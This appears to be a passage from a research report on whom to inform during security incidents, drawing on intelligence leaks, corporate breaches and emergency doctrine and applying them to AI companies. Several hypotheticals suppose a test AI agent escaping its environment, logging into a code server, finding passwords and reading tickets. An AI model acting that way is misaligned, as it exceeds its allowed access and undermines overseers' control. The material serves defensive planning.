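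Suppose an office receives 1,000 leads a year and only one concerns a real plot. Its analysts flag the 50 most suspicious, and these have an 80% chance of including the real one. Each flagged lead has, on average, a 1.6% chance of being the real one. If the real lead was among the 50, an investigator reading the files afterwards sees only that the analysts had it and treated it like the other 49.

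The commission was also cautious about what better sharing would have achieved. It thought a wider search might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, but only with luck. Stopping the two men at the border would probably not have prevented the attacks on its own, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other members failed to enter the country. Some FBI witnesses said agents who found them could only have followed them onto the planes. The commission disagreed because the authorities could have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

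Hindsight is a weaker objection to the findings about New York. Three months before the attacks, the agents asked where the other photographs were, and in August their colleague objected to being excluded. They had already identified information and expertise that the investigation needed, even though they didn't know what was coming. An inquiry can rely more on concerns raised at the time than on a file that became important only afterwards.

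### From need-to-know to need-to-share

The 9/11 Commission argued that need-to-know assumes officials can tell beforehand who will need a piece of information. Officials also risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commission wanted to replace the need-to-know culture with a "need-to-share" one.

Its proposal limited sharing more than the slogan suggested. An agency would separate what it had learned from how it had learned it, and begin each report with the version that the most people could read. Readers could ask for more detail, and the system would grant or refuse each request and record who made it. Agencies could search one another's databases, but controls would apply to individual pieces of data, so joining the network would not give an agency access to everything on it.

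Suppose an intercepted phone call reveals that a suspect is travelling to New York. The first version of the report gives the suspect's name and the journey. An investigator who recognises the name can ask how the agency knows, and her request leaves a record. Under the older system she might never have asked, because she wouldn't have known the report existed.

An AI company could write incident notices in the same way. It might tell all its security and alignment staff that an agent has used an unexpected route out of a test environment and name the affected service, while restricting access to the details of the exploit. If the suspect is an employee, though, even learning that the company is investigating that service could help him.

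Congress acted on part of the commission's advice in 2004. It created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, established the National Counterterrorism Center and ordered steps to make sharing easier, according to the Center for Public Integrity. These changes reduced some barriers, but Garicano and Posner warned that centralised intelligence can also encourage herding. Wider access also let one dishonest or disaffected person take much more information.

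### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. About 250,000 of them were State Department cables. These were available on a military network with hundreds of thousands of users, few of whom needed cables from embassies around the world.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. The NSA had put many of them on an internal site so that analysts could read and discuss them. Officials said his copying was hard to notice because his duties included moving sensitive files to safer places. Snowden said he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and many people regard him as a whistle-blower. A company that conceals a serious incident from its staff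 could face an employee with similar motives.

In both cases agencies had made documents easier to reach without adequately monitoring what people did with them. The size of the networks mattered too. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's study, four people per million each year, a network with 500,000 users has an 86% chance of at least one leak in a year, while one with 5,000 users has a 2% chance. Grimes's estimates are rough, but they suggest that these leaks are a poor guide to the risk of briefing 50 colleagues about an incident. The leaks are more relevant to a company that lets every employee search all its incident files.

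Jack Teixeira worked in technical support for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. The Daily Beast reports that he posted photos of hundreds of classified documents on the chat platform Discord. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit knew of up to four questionable incidents but apparently did not fully report them above the squadron. Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, lists their deliberate failure to report concerns and the unit's poor security culture among the main contributing causes.

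His colleagues had noticed him looking for intelligence that he didn't need for his job. Supervisors had told him to stop, but he continued. Three people who knew they should report him kept quiet, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. According to the inspector general, a report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks themselves. Although this is one of the best-known cases of excessive sharing, it also involved colleagues withholding evidence from people who could have cut off his access.

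The inspector general also criticised the unit's practice of giving technical staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Feynman had done much the same for his computing group, but the unit's briefings contained more secret information than technicians needed to understand their mission. Regular attendance also made it harder for colleagues to question why a technician was reading intelligence. A company can explain the purpose of a job without giving staff the underlying files.

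### The controls that followed

After Manning's leak, the State Department cut its cable database off from the military network, and the Pentagon stopped most computers on its secret network from copying files to removable discs and drives. In 2011 the president ordered agencies to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Cutting off the database withdrew information from readers, while the other two changes let people keep reading documents but made it harder to remove them unnoticed.

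After the Snowden leaks, the NSA began requiring a second administrator for some sensitive tasks, a practice known as the two-person rule. It also announced plans to cut its system administrators by about 90%. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. Administrators need access to keep the systems running, but requiring a second person can make secret copying harder. Two-person control is especially relevant to model weights, since a single unsupervised copy could be enough for a thief.

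The Air Force disciplined 15 people over the Teixeira case and removed the commander of the wing that included his unit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The Air Force also set out steps to regulate access to classified data, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Pentagon ordered closer supervision of top-secret material and the secure rooms where people read it.

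These measures only partly reversed need-to-share. Agencies kept the national centres Congress had created for pooling intelligence, but restricted who could browse and copy documents. The commission had proposed something close to this in 2004, when it asked for controls on data and a record of who had opened it. No public study has measured how many useful discoveries analysts missed after losing access.

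### The secrets that held

Official inquiries rarely examine operations that went well, so they can show how secrecy caused harm in particular cases but not how often it does. Suppose investigators study 20 failures and find that someone withheld important information in 16 of them. If a study of 20 successes also found withheld information in 16, secrecy would be equally common in both groups and would not distinguish failures from successes.

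The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan suggests what the missing cases might look like. American officials kept the planning to a small circle and did not warn Pakistan, but they rehearsed the assault on full-size models of his compound and had a separate team of analysts challenge the evidence that he was there. Holloway's group had found both of these checks missing in 1980. One helicopter still crashed, partly because the practice site had chain-link fencing where the real compound had solid walls that trapped air from the rotors. The raid is only one success, but it shows that a secret operation can include independent review and a rehearsal.

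Inquiries into leaks have the opposite bias. The documents that Manning took became widely known, but nobody investigated the cases where an analyst found a useful cable on the same network and solved a problem. A reader who studied only Manning and Snowden would probably favour too little sharing, just as one who studied only September 11 would probably favour too much.

The people who commission inquiries may also influence what investigators say. The Joint Chiefs, who had approved the Iran plan, appointed the group that reviewed it. According to the internal memo, the group had avoided being personal. The memo assigned more responsibility for excessive secrecy to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others. Even true findings about poor communication can be convenient, because they spread the blame widely.

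An AI company can collect better evidence from its own incidents if it includes those that ended well. Each time it restricts information, it can record who was given access at first, who was added later and what the people added later already knew. If they often knew something that would have changed the response on the first day, the initial access lists are too short.

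## Corporate cyber incidents and interviews with responders

A company that discusses a break-in over its own email and chat may be revealing its plans to the intruder. This is the strongest argument for a closed response channel, and real cases support it.

### Intruders on the crisis call

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. They bought stolen passwords, talked help desks into resetting others, and paid employees to let them in. Microsoft (2022) reports that in some attacks they copied a victim's data and then deleted some of its systems, which set off the victim's crisis response. The hackers then joined the calls and chat channels where staff were discussing the damage. Microsoft judged that this showed the hackers how much the victim knew and gave them a place to make their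 demands.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel of US government and industry experts, adds that the group once took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched. The board found that highly effective organisations used out-of-band channels, which intruders could not monitor. It drew on nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but some victims refused to take part. It also did not compare similar companies with and without such channels, though an intruder who can listen to a response call can learn what responders plan to do before they act.

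A closed channel can include many people if their identities are checked. Microsoft advised companies to verify everyone on a response call by sight or sound, and to plan an out-of-band channel that would last for several days. A call with 60 verified employees is better protected against a stranger with a stolen password than a call with six people whose identities nobody has checked. Faces and voices are weaker proof of identity than they were in 2022, because software can now imitate both. Calling an employee back isn't foolproof either, since Lapsus$ could redirect a phone number to its own handset. Codes that staff exchange in person before an incident are safer.

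These checks don't stop an employee who is working for the intruder. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week for inside access to phone companies. Telling fewer people about the response does help against such an employee.

But telling too few people can help the intruder. A help-desk worker who doesn't know that someone is impersonating her colleagues may reset another password for the impersonator. The board also found that some victims needed to shut down systems to contain an attack but didn't know which ones they could safely switch off. The engineer who runs a database could probably tell responders right away whether it is safe to switch off, if they had a safe way to ask her.

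Responders may also need to hide their own names. Hackers loosely connected with Lapsus$ published security professionals' personal details, and some made false emergency calls to send armed police to the professionals' homes. Covert network theory, which measures secrecy by how many members stay hidden, applies better to these attacks than to most corporate incidents.

### The mailboxes at Microsoft

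Microsoft (2024) reports that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group it describes as sponsored by the Russian state, got into an old test account in late November 2023 by trying likely passwords on many accounts. The group used that account's permissions to open a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, first looking for information about itself. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and removed the group's access to the mailboxes about a day later, according to TechTarget.

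Some of the mailboxes belonged to senior leaders and to cybersecurity and legal staff, who are likely to be on any short list of people told about an incident. If an intruder can read one mailbox in 100, chosen at random, he has a 5% chance of seeing an email sent to five people and a 39% chance of seeing one sent to 50. But if he chooses the security chief's mailbox, he can read an email to her whether it also goes to four colleagues or 49, while an out-of-band channel protects a group of either size.

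Midnight Blizzard was reading Microsoft's email for weeks before the company knew about the incident, so responders did not yet have an incident channel to restrict. Companies that study particular attackers therefore need to protect their files on those attackers at all times. An AI company's notes on how it recognises a group's accounts would be an obvious target. Microsoft did not say whether Midnight Blizzard found anything useful about itself, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would have helped to protect those files better.

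### Equifax's cover story

In 2017 intruders spent 76 days inside Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, and stole personal data on about 148 million people. Equifax noticed them on 29 July and announced the breach on 7 September. *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, describes two internal projects during those weeks, Project Sierra to investigate the breach and Project Sparta to build a website where consumers could check whether their data had been stolen.

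Equifax told Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager who worked on the website, that the site was for an unnamed potential client. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, charged him with insider trading in 2018. According to the SEC, he worked out from the information he received that the victim was Equifax itself, and bought options that would pay if its shares fell. The shares dropped nearly 14% after the announcement, and he made more than $75,000.

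Jun Ying, the chief information officer of an Equifax business unit, also guessed that Equifax had been breached. He texted a colleague, "We may be the one breached." He looked up how a breach had affected a competitor's share price, then sold shares worth more than $950,000. A judge later sentenced him to four months in prison.

Equifax had a defensible reason for keeping its breach quiet. Its chief executive told Congress that the company had to prepare for more attacks once the news was out. Telling employees that the breach was at a client also kept it out of the news until Equifax was ready to announce it. But a false explanation creates problems that a refusal to explain does not. A company can't easily warn employees against trading on news of its breach while telling them the breach happened elsewhere. An employee who believes she is working for a client also has no reason to mention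 what she knows about her own company's systems.

The website was overloaded as soon as it opened, and Equifax's Twitter account sent some people to an imitation of it. The House report attributes these problems to poor preparation. The cover story may have made preparation harder, but there is no good evidence that it did.

In March 2017, Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people about a dangerous flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the mailing list left out a developer who knew Equifax was using the software. His manager was on the list but did not forward the message. Intruders got in through the flaw two months later. Secrecy had nothing to do with this failure, and adding several hundred more people to the list at random might not have helped.

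### Who knew at Uber

Joseph Sullivan became chief security officer of Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker had found a login key in code posted publicly. In October 2016 hackers found the same type of key in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The files were unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that it encrypted such data.

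Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers, who agreed to delete the data. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes what he told other people.

| Who | What Sullivan told them |
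|---|---|
| Travis Kalanick, chief executive in 2016 | The hackers had signed the "contract" |
| The general counsel, Uber's top lawyer | Nothing about these events, although he told other employees otherwise |
| The FTC | Nothing about the breach; he also approved new statements that the data was encrypted |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive from 2017 | There had been a hack, but no data had been downloaded; he left out the scale of the breach and the size of the payment |

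Misleading Uber employees into thinking the general counsel knew about the incident may have done as much damage as keeping the general counsel uninformed. An engineer worried about the FTC would have had little reason to raise her concern if she thought the general counsel already knew. A company can make this kind of deception harder by letting every responder contact the general counsel directly.

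The list should include a lawyer who does not report to the person running the response. Requiring just any lawyer would not be enough. Sullivan was a former federal prosecutor who also held the title of deputy general counsel, so he could have met that requirement himself.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November.

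Sullivan argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him for staying silent when he personally had no duty to tell the FTC. The judges didn't decide whether such silence could support a conviction, because Uber did have a duty to disclose and they saw no reasonable possibility that the jury had convicted him without also finding that he caused the company to break it. They also rejected his claim that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful. In June 2026 he was still asking the Supreme Court to take the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

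Prosecutors charged Sullivan with concealing the breach from the government. Keeping an incident team small is not a crime, but secrecy within Uber made that concealment easier. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

### When lawyers limit the record

Many companies now hire outside lawyers to run the response to a breach, partly because legal privilege can keep some of the investigation out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

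Several lawyers had become stricter after a 2020 ruling against Capital One. A judge ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to people suing it, partly because the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees. In the leak-and-catch model, sharing does harm only when someone leaks. After this ruling, a lawyer may see a legal risk in every additional reader, even if none of them leaks.

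Most lawyers also limited strategic conversations to a "control group" of key decision-makers. Employees with the most technical knowledge might join a call, answer questions and then have to leave. Suppose an engineer tells the group that a server sends a large backup every Sunday. If someone mentions after she leaves that the suspicious transfers all happened on Sundays, the person most likely to connect the two facts is no longer on the call.

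Some investigators had to send requests for information through the lawyers, and one warned that evidence could disappear in the meantime. Many lawyers preferred to hire an investigation firm that had never worked for the victim, because they thought a court was more likely to protect its work. The new firm then had to learn the victim's network during the emergency.

Without a written report, IT staff can't later show managers an expert's advice when asking for money to fix a weakness, and new employees can't read what went wrong. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the victim had defended itself well, so companies have worse records of the incidents they most need to learn from.

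The lawyers had answers to some of these criticisms. Many thought spoken recommendations were enough, and some complained that investigators' written ones were boilerplate or advertisements for more work. The lawyers also worried about early theories that turn out to be wrong, since an opposing lawyer could use an email containing one. In one case, a chief executive decided that intruders had got in through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed that the attack had started earlier. The preference for a new firm also has a better justification than privilege, because a firm that ran the victim's defences might play down its own mistakes.

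Other lawyers, Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024), put more of the blame on lawsuits and regulators, which they argue are straining the traditional privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had been hacked. Lawyers can be expected to advise clients not to write documents that a regulator may later demand.

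Both arguments may be right, since the fear of lawsuits can be reasonable for each company and still leave all of them less secure. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' general counsels, and they acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Nobody has measured how many breaches became worse because a lawyer limited the discussion. The strictest habits were more typical of law firms that handle large numbers of breaches for insurers. A leading AI company would probably hire a larger, more expensive firm, and lawyers at those firms were more likely to judge each case separately.

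Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover incident response whether or not a lawyer was involved. It would protect messages between a company's own technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers or regulators without losing the privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose more of the underlying evidence, so that people harmed by a breach could still hold the companies responsible.

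A company can share more with its engineers without waiting for that reform. Privilege protects communications and some preparatory work, but not the underlying facts. Ordinary server logs existed before the lawyers got involved, and a court can usually order a company to produce them no matter how many employees have read them. Showing the logs to more engineers therefore carries little legal risk. Lawyers worry mostly about what those engineers write about the logs afterwards.

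### Lessons that stay with the response team

A response team may also fail to pass on what it learns even when no lawyer is stopping it. In 2012, Atif Ahmad, Justin Hadgkiss and Tobias Ruighaver published a case study of incident response at a large global financial institution. The response team followed detailed best-practice guidelines but concentrated on technical fixes and keeping the business running. What it learned did little to improve the institution's security policies or risk assessment.

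The institution reviewed few incidents, and it chose them by how much harm they had done. Ahmad and his colleagues argued that it should also review near misses and minor incidents that it could learn from. At an AI company, an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails has done no damage, so a team that ranks incidents by harm might close the case quickly. The attempt could still reveal more about the company's safeguards than a long outage would.

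The study recommended what organisational researchers call double-loop learning, in which people correct a fault and then ask whether the rule or assumption behind it was wrong. If an agent finds a password in a shared folder, the response team can change the password. But someone also has to ask why the company assumed that agents would not search shared folders, and the people who can change that policy may never have heard about the incident.

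A 2015 case study of an Australian financial organisation, by Ahmad, Sean Maynard and Graeme Shanks, also found serious weaknesses in incident response and proposed a way to use the lessons from it in security management. The two cases show that incident reports can stay within a team even when nobody has classified them, though two financial organisations from more than a decade ago can't show how common the problem is. To fix it, responders need a regular way to pass lessons to the people who set policy, which relaxing need-to-know rules would not create.

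### Three motives for secrecy

People who restrict information about a corporate incident may want to keep it from an intruder, limit the company's legal liability or avoid embarrassment. Whatever their motive, they may say they are protecting the investigation, but each motive justifies different restrictions.

| Motive | Who must not find out | What the company can reasonably restrict | When the reason ends |
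|---|---|---|---|
| Denying information to an intruder | The intruder and anyone helping him | Channels he can read, and details of what responders have discovered | When he has lost access and the details would no longer help him |
| Limiting liability | Opponents in a lawsuit | Legal advice and written speculation about fault | When the legal risk has passed, possibly years later |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Anyone who might think less of the company or a manager | Nothing that responders, lawyers or directors need | It never justifies keeping them uninformed |

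The first two motives can conflict. A chat app that deletes messages after a day leaves less for an intruder to read, but it may destroy evidence the company has a legal duty to keep. Responders who move to an out-of-band channel therefore need to agree with the lawyers on how to save a copy the intruder can't reach.

Embarrassment is the hardest motive to identify, because few people admit to it and it often accompanies a more legitimate one. At Uber, Sullivan's team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly" after what the company had told the FTC. The team had some reason to be discreet while it was looking for the hackers. But once they had signed the agreement, keeping the general counsel uninformed withheld nothing from the hackers, who already knew what they had taken.

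Protecting an individual from embarrassment can be reasonable. If an employee gave her password to someone posing as the help desk, responders need to know how he persuaded her, but most of them don't need her name. Leaving out her name may also make other employees more willing to report being tricked.

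## Emergency and security doctrine on who is told

If a company waits for an incident before deciding whom to tell, whoever is available at the time will make the choice. The company can make part of that choice beforehand by adopting written doctrine. The main documents come from emergency services, cybersecurity and software operations. Their guidance on secrecy conflicts because they were written for different kinds of emergency.

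To compare emergency and security doctrine, suppose a monitoring alert wakes a company's on-call security engineer at 2 a.m. An AI agent that was being tested on its hacking skills has logged in to the company's code server, which is outside its test environment. The engineer can't tell whether the agent broke out, a researcher gave it access for the test, or a human intruder is using its account.

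### One commander, many briefings

The Incident Command System (ICS) began as a way for firefighters from different agencies to work together. It is now part of a US framework called the National Incident Management System (NIMS). *Course Introduction*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces NIMS to a 1970s firefighting project in California. FEMA published the first NIMS document in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017.

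Under the Incident Command System, one commander runs the response, or several agencies form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives. Officers for safety, public information and relations with other agencies report directly to the commander. An operations section carries out the response, a planning section collects information and writes the plan, a logistics section finds people and equipment, and a finance section tracks costs.

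FEMA teaches that each responder takes orders from one supervisor. Assignments and requests for equipment go through the chain of command, but any two responders can exchange information directly. Under these rules, an infrastructure engineer could phone the researcher running the test and ask what the agent was trying to do, but he could not tell her to shut the test down, since that order has to come from her supervisor.

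The incident action plan sets objectives for a fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours, and gives each team its assignment, its radio channels and any hazards it should know about. In a small incident, the commander can give the plan orally. The planning section maintains the common operating picture, which should reach all command and coordination sites, according to FEMA's *Communications and Information Management*. Responders to an ordinary flood or fire have little use for need-to-know because they face no adversary who could exploit the plan.

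### Investigators inside an open structure

Some emergencies have a culprit, and FEMA's *National Incident Management System Intelligence/Investigations Function Guidance and Field Operations Guide* (2013) explains how to add investigators to an ICS response. It covers terrorist attacks and shootings, but also cases that may not involve a crime, such as disease outbreaks and transport accidents.

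According to FEMA's *Intelligence/Investigations Function in ICS*, the commander decides whether investigators work within the planning or operations section, on the commander's own staff or in a section of their own. The 2013 guide recommends a separate section when the incident involves a crime or terrorism. Riecker's *NIMS Intel and Investigations Function* attributes the original guidance largely to commanders in the New York City Police Department, and lists restrictions on the investigators' information among the reasons for choosing a particular arrangement.

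A separate investigations section works in a secure area "a reasonable distance" from the command post and from operations, with its own radio channels if necessary. It gives sensitive information only to authorised people who need it. To avoid isolating the investigators, FEMA has the two sections exchange specialists, so that someone from operations works in the investigators' area and an investigator works with operations. At an AI company, an engineer restoring the code server could swap places with a security investigator. Each would then hear about problems that their own team could help with.

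Investigators also rewrite what they learn for wider audiences. A tearline report, like the layered reports the 9/11 Commission proposed, keeps the most sensitive details above a line and puts a less secret version below it, which the reader can detach and pass on.

Urgency overrides some of the restrictions. Investigators must immediately send information about a threat to the incident commander and the operations chief. Information that affects the safety of responders or the public "can and should be shared" with appropriate senior staff, although someone still has to judge who is appropriate. An AI company would need its own equivalent of danger to life, because an agent in a code server may not physically threaten anyone. One workable rule would be to give anyone who can stop a runaway agent whatever information they need to do so.

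Investigators can keep their findings secret without hiding the investigation. FEMA wants them to confer with the other sections so that nobody disturbs a crime scene. An engineer who restarts the code server as a precaution could erase the memory that shows how the agent got in. Unless he is a suspect, he should know about the investigation, even if he doesn't know its findings.

### What NIST changed

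The standard American reference on cyber incidents is NIST Special Publication 800-61. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the 2012 edition with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare, and a specialist team could usually finish its work within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people across the company, including senior leaders, lawyers, human resources staff and the owners of affected systems. The owners may know which systems to restore first, and they need regular updates. Responders should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for a final review.

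Revision 3 therefore involves more people than the 2012 edition did, but gives less detail about how to reach them. The 2012 edition listed whom responders typically notify and suggested several ways to do it, including a recorded voicemail greeting and paper notices on doors. Nelson and colleagues concluded that a single fixed publication could no longer keep up with such details. Each organisation has to write its own procedures on what staff must report, to whom and when. A company that adopts Revision 3 without writing these procedures has agreed to inform everyone who is needed, but an engineer responding to an incident at 2 a.m. has no list of people to contact.

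Some guidance restricts incident records to authorised staff, because the records may describe flaws that an attacker exploited or name employees who may have done something wrong. The incident lead is often responsible for protecting these records. But Nelson and colleagues also want the findings from log analysis to be accessible to responders and other authorised staff at all times. A company could follow both recommendations by giving responders broad access to technical evidence while restricting the parts of the record that name individuals.

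The guidance only partly fits AI incidents. NIST's definition of an incident includes a violation of security policy, so the agent's unauthorised login would count even if no human meant any harm. But all seven examples that follow the definition involve an attacker. An engineer who learned incident response from those examples might spend the first hour looking for an intruder and never call the researcher who gave the agent its task.

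The word "escalation" can also cause confusion. Nelson and colleagues generally use it for adding resources or time, and "elevation" for involving higher management, but many people use "escalation" for both. If the security engineer writes that she has escalated the alert, she may mean that she woke two colleagues, while her director assumes that a vice-president knows.

### Channels an intruder cannot read

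In 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on investigating intrusions. They listed discussing the response over the affected network as a common mistake and told responders to keep all communications out-of-band. They also warned against blocking an attacker's servers or resetting passwords too early, since the attacker may notice and change methods.

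The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises ransomware victims to coordinate by phone while they isolate their systems, because an attacker who learns of the plan could spread the ransomware before the systems are isolated. CISA's 2021 playbooks for federal agencies also recommend phoning the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. Some attackers do listen in on the response, as members of Lapsus$ did when they joined their victims' crisis calls.

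The same advice applies to an agent, but responders have to consider the ticketing system as well as email and chat. An agent that can read code may also be able to read the tickets engineers use to record faults and assign work. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider creating a ticket automatically for certain types of alert. This saves time in most incidents, but in the 2 a.m. case it could put the alert where the agent can read it before any human has decided whom to tell.

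### Labels that travel with information

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it and published version 2.0 in 2022. *Traffic Light Protocol* summarises most of the current labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients; in a meeting, only those present |
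| AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | Members of the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other cybersecurity teams, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright |

*Traffic Light Protocol* lets a source choose the label RED when others cannot act on the information without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. Whatever the label, a recipient who wants to share the information more widely must get the source's explicit permission. This rule already appeared in version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

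Suppose the agent got into the code server through a flaw in another company's software. The AI company could send that supplier a report on the flaw marked AMBER+STRICT. The supplier's engineers could then start repairing it, but the supplier could not use the report to warn its other customers until the AI company agreed. Plain AMBER would let the supplier warn the customers who needed to know, but would increase the risk that somebody would exploit the flaw before the repair was ready.

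The labels depend on recipients' judgement and good faith. In a talk about version 2.0, CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national incident response team, listed how to keep AMBER from becoming GREEN in practice as an open question. This can happen easily because each recipient decides which colleagues and clients need to know. Labels can also contradict each other. The slides from that talk carry both "TLP:CLEAR", which allows anyone to read them, and "Confidential to M3AAWG Members", probably because the second phrase was part of the conference's template.

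### Google's incident document

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes how the company adapted ICS for software outages. An incident commander assigns the work, an operations lead directs repairs, a communications lead keeps other people informed, and a planning lead handles longer-term tasks such as arranging the next shift. One person may fill several roles.

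Only the operations team may change the system during an incident. The book illustrates why with an invented outage, in which a helpful colleague makes a change without telling the engineer in charge and brings down the servers that were still working. Need-to-know would not have prevented this, because the colleague knew about the outage but not who was coordinating the repairs.

Google's engineers advise declaring an incident early, as soon as a problem needs a second team, is visible to customers, or remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated work. The commander then keeps a live document that several people can edit at once. It lists the current status, who holds each role, the remaining tasks, a timeline and the conditions for ending the incident. The engineers accept a messy document as long as it works, and suggest keeping the most important information at the top. When a shift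 ends, the outgoing commander explicitly hands over command and stays until the next commander acknowledges it.

Such a document is an easy and effective way to maintain a common operating picture during an outage, because a broken server can't exploit the information in it. The team that runs Google Docs nevertheless keeps its incident notes in another product, since Google Docs might be down when the team needs them. A company responding to a runaway agent should likewise keep its notes where the agent can't reach them.

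### The 2 a.m. alert, minute by minute

None of these documents sets a timetable for an event like this. The timetable below illustrates how a company could combine them.

| Time | Who is told | What they learn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | On-call security engineer | The agent's account has logged in to the code server | NIST: alerts go to responders |
| 2:05 | Researcher running the test, by phone | The server and the account; she replies that the login was not part of the test | ICS: responders exchange information directly |
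| 2:10 | Incident commander and operations lead | Everything known so far | Google: needing a second team makes it an incident |
| 2:15 | Owner of the code server | The account and the time of the login, with a request not to restart the server | NIST: involve system owners; FEMA: protect evidence |
| 2:30 | On-call lawyer and a senior executive | A summary and the decisions they have to make | NIST: involve legal staff and leadership |
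| 3:00 | Other on-call engineers | The account name and what to search for, without details of the flaw | NIST: check other possible targets; FEMA: tearline reports |
| 4:00 | Supplier of the server's software | The flaw, marked AMBER+STRICT | TLP |
| 8:00 | Day team | The live document and a spoken handover | Google and ICS |

The commander faces the hardest conflict at 2:10, when she must decide whether to stop the agent. Google's engineers would first limit the damage and restore service, while preserving evidence. The five governments advise against alerting an intruder too soon. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to balance quick recovery against the value of observing an attacker. They note that some organisations divert attackers into a decoy system to gather evidence. They want responders to consult the legal department before doing this, because the attacker could reach other systems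 during the delay.

If the test agent acted alone, the company can probably pause it and study its logs, so there is little to gain from watching it continue. If a human intruder is using the account, pausing the agent may warn the intruder. The commander could reasonably pause it anyway, because an agent inside the code server can do a lot of damage in an hour.

Watching the intruder would also require telling more people. The code server's owner would normally lock an account that had logged in without permission. If the commander wants it left open, she has to ask him, and he will want to know why.

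Another conflict arises at 4:00 if the supplier answers the security engineer personally with a warning marked RED. Under TLP she may not pass it to the incident commander, but FEMA's guidance is that threat information should go to the commander at once. She would have to ask the supplier for permission, which could take hours if its office is closed. A company can avoid this by agreeing with its main suppliers that urgent warnings will go to the whole incident team, including whoever is in command.

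These documents also include no instruction for the commander to call an alignment researcher, who might recognise the agent's behaviour from earlier tests. NIST's list of technology staff could include one, but a tired engineer reading it during a night-time incident would probably think of network and software specialists. OpenAI has begun to address misalignment in its response plan. At a company that has not, the alignment team may first hear about the incident from the day shift.

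### Evidence from fires and exercises

In 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published one of the main studies supporting ICS. They examined a California fire department that used the system and found that its formal hierarchy was more flexible than it looked. Decisions could move temporarily to whoever had the relevant expertise, without changing anyone's official rank. Crews could improvise within limits. If an approach was failing, the commander could pull everyone back and start again with a different plan.

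An AI company could copy these habits. The researcher who designed the agent's test could direct the technical work while the commander stayed in charge of people and communication. If an hour's search for a human intruder turned up nothing, the commander could stop it and send everyone back to the logs. This helps when responders have started with the wrong explanation, because otherwise each new person joins the same misdirected search.

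However, Bigley and Roberts studied a single department, and firefighters train together and see many similar fires. In 2006 Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre argued that ICS works best under roughly those conditions, when its users already belong to a community, the tasks are routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerge during the response. They considered ICS a partial solution to organising disaster response and doubted that one structure could suit every organisation and event.

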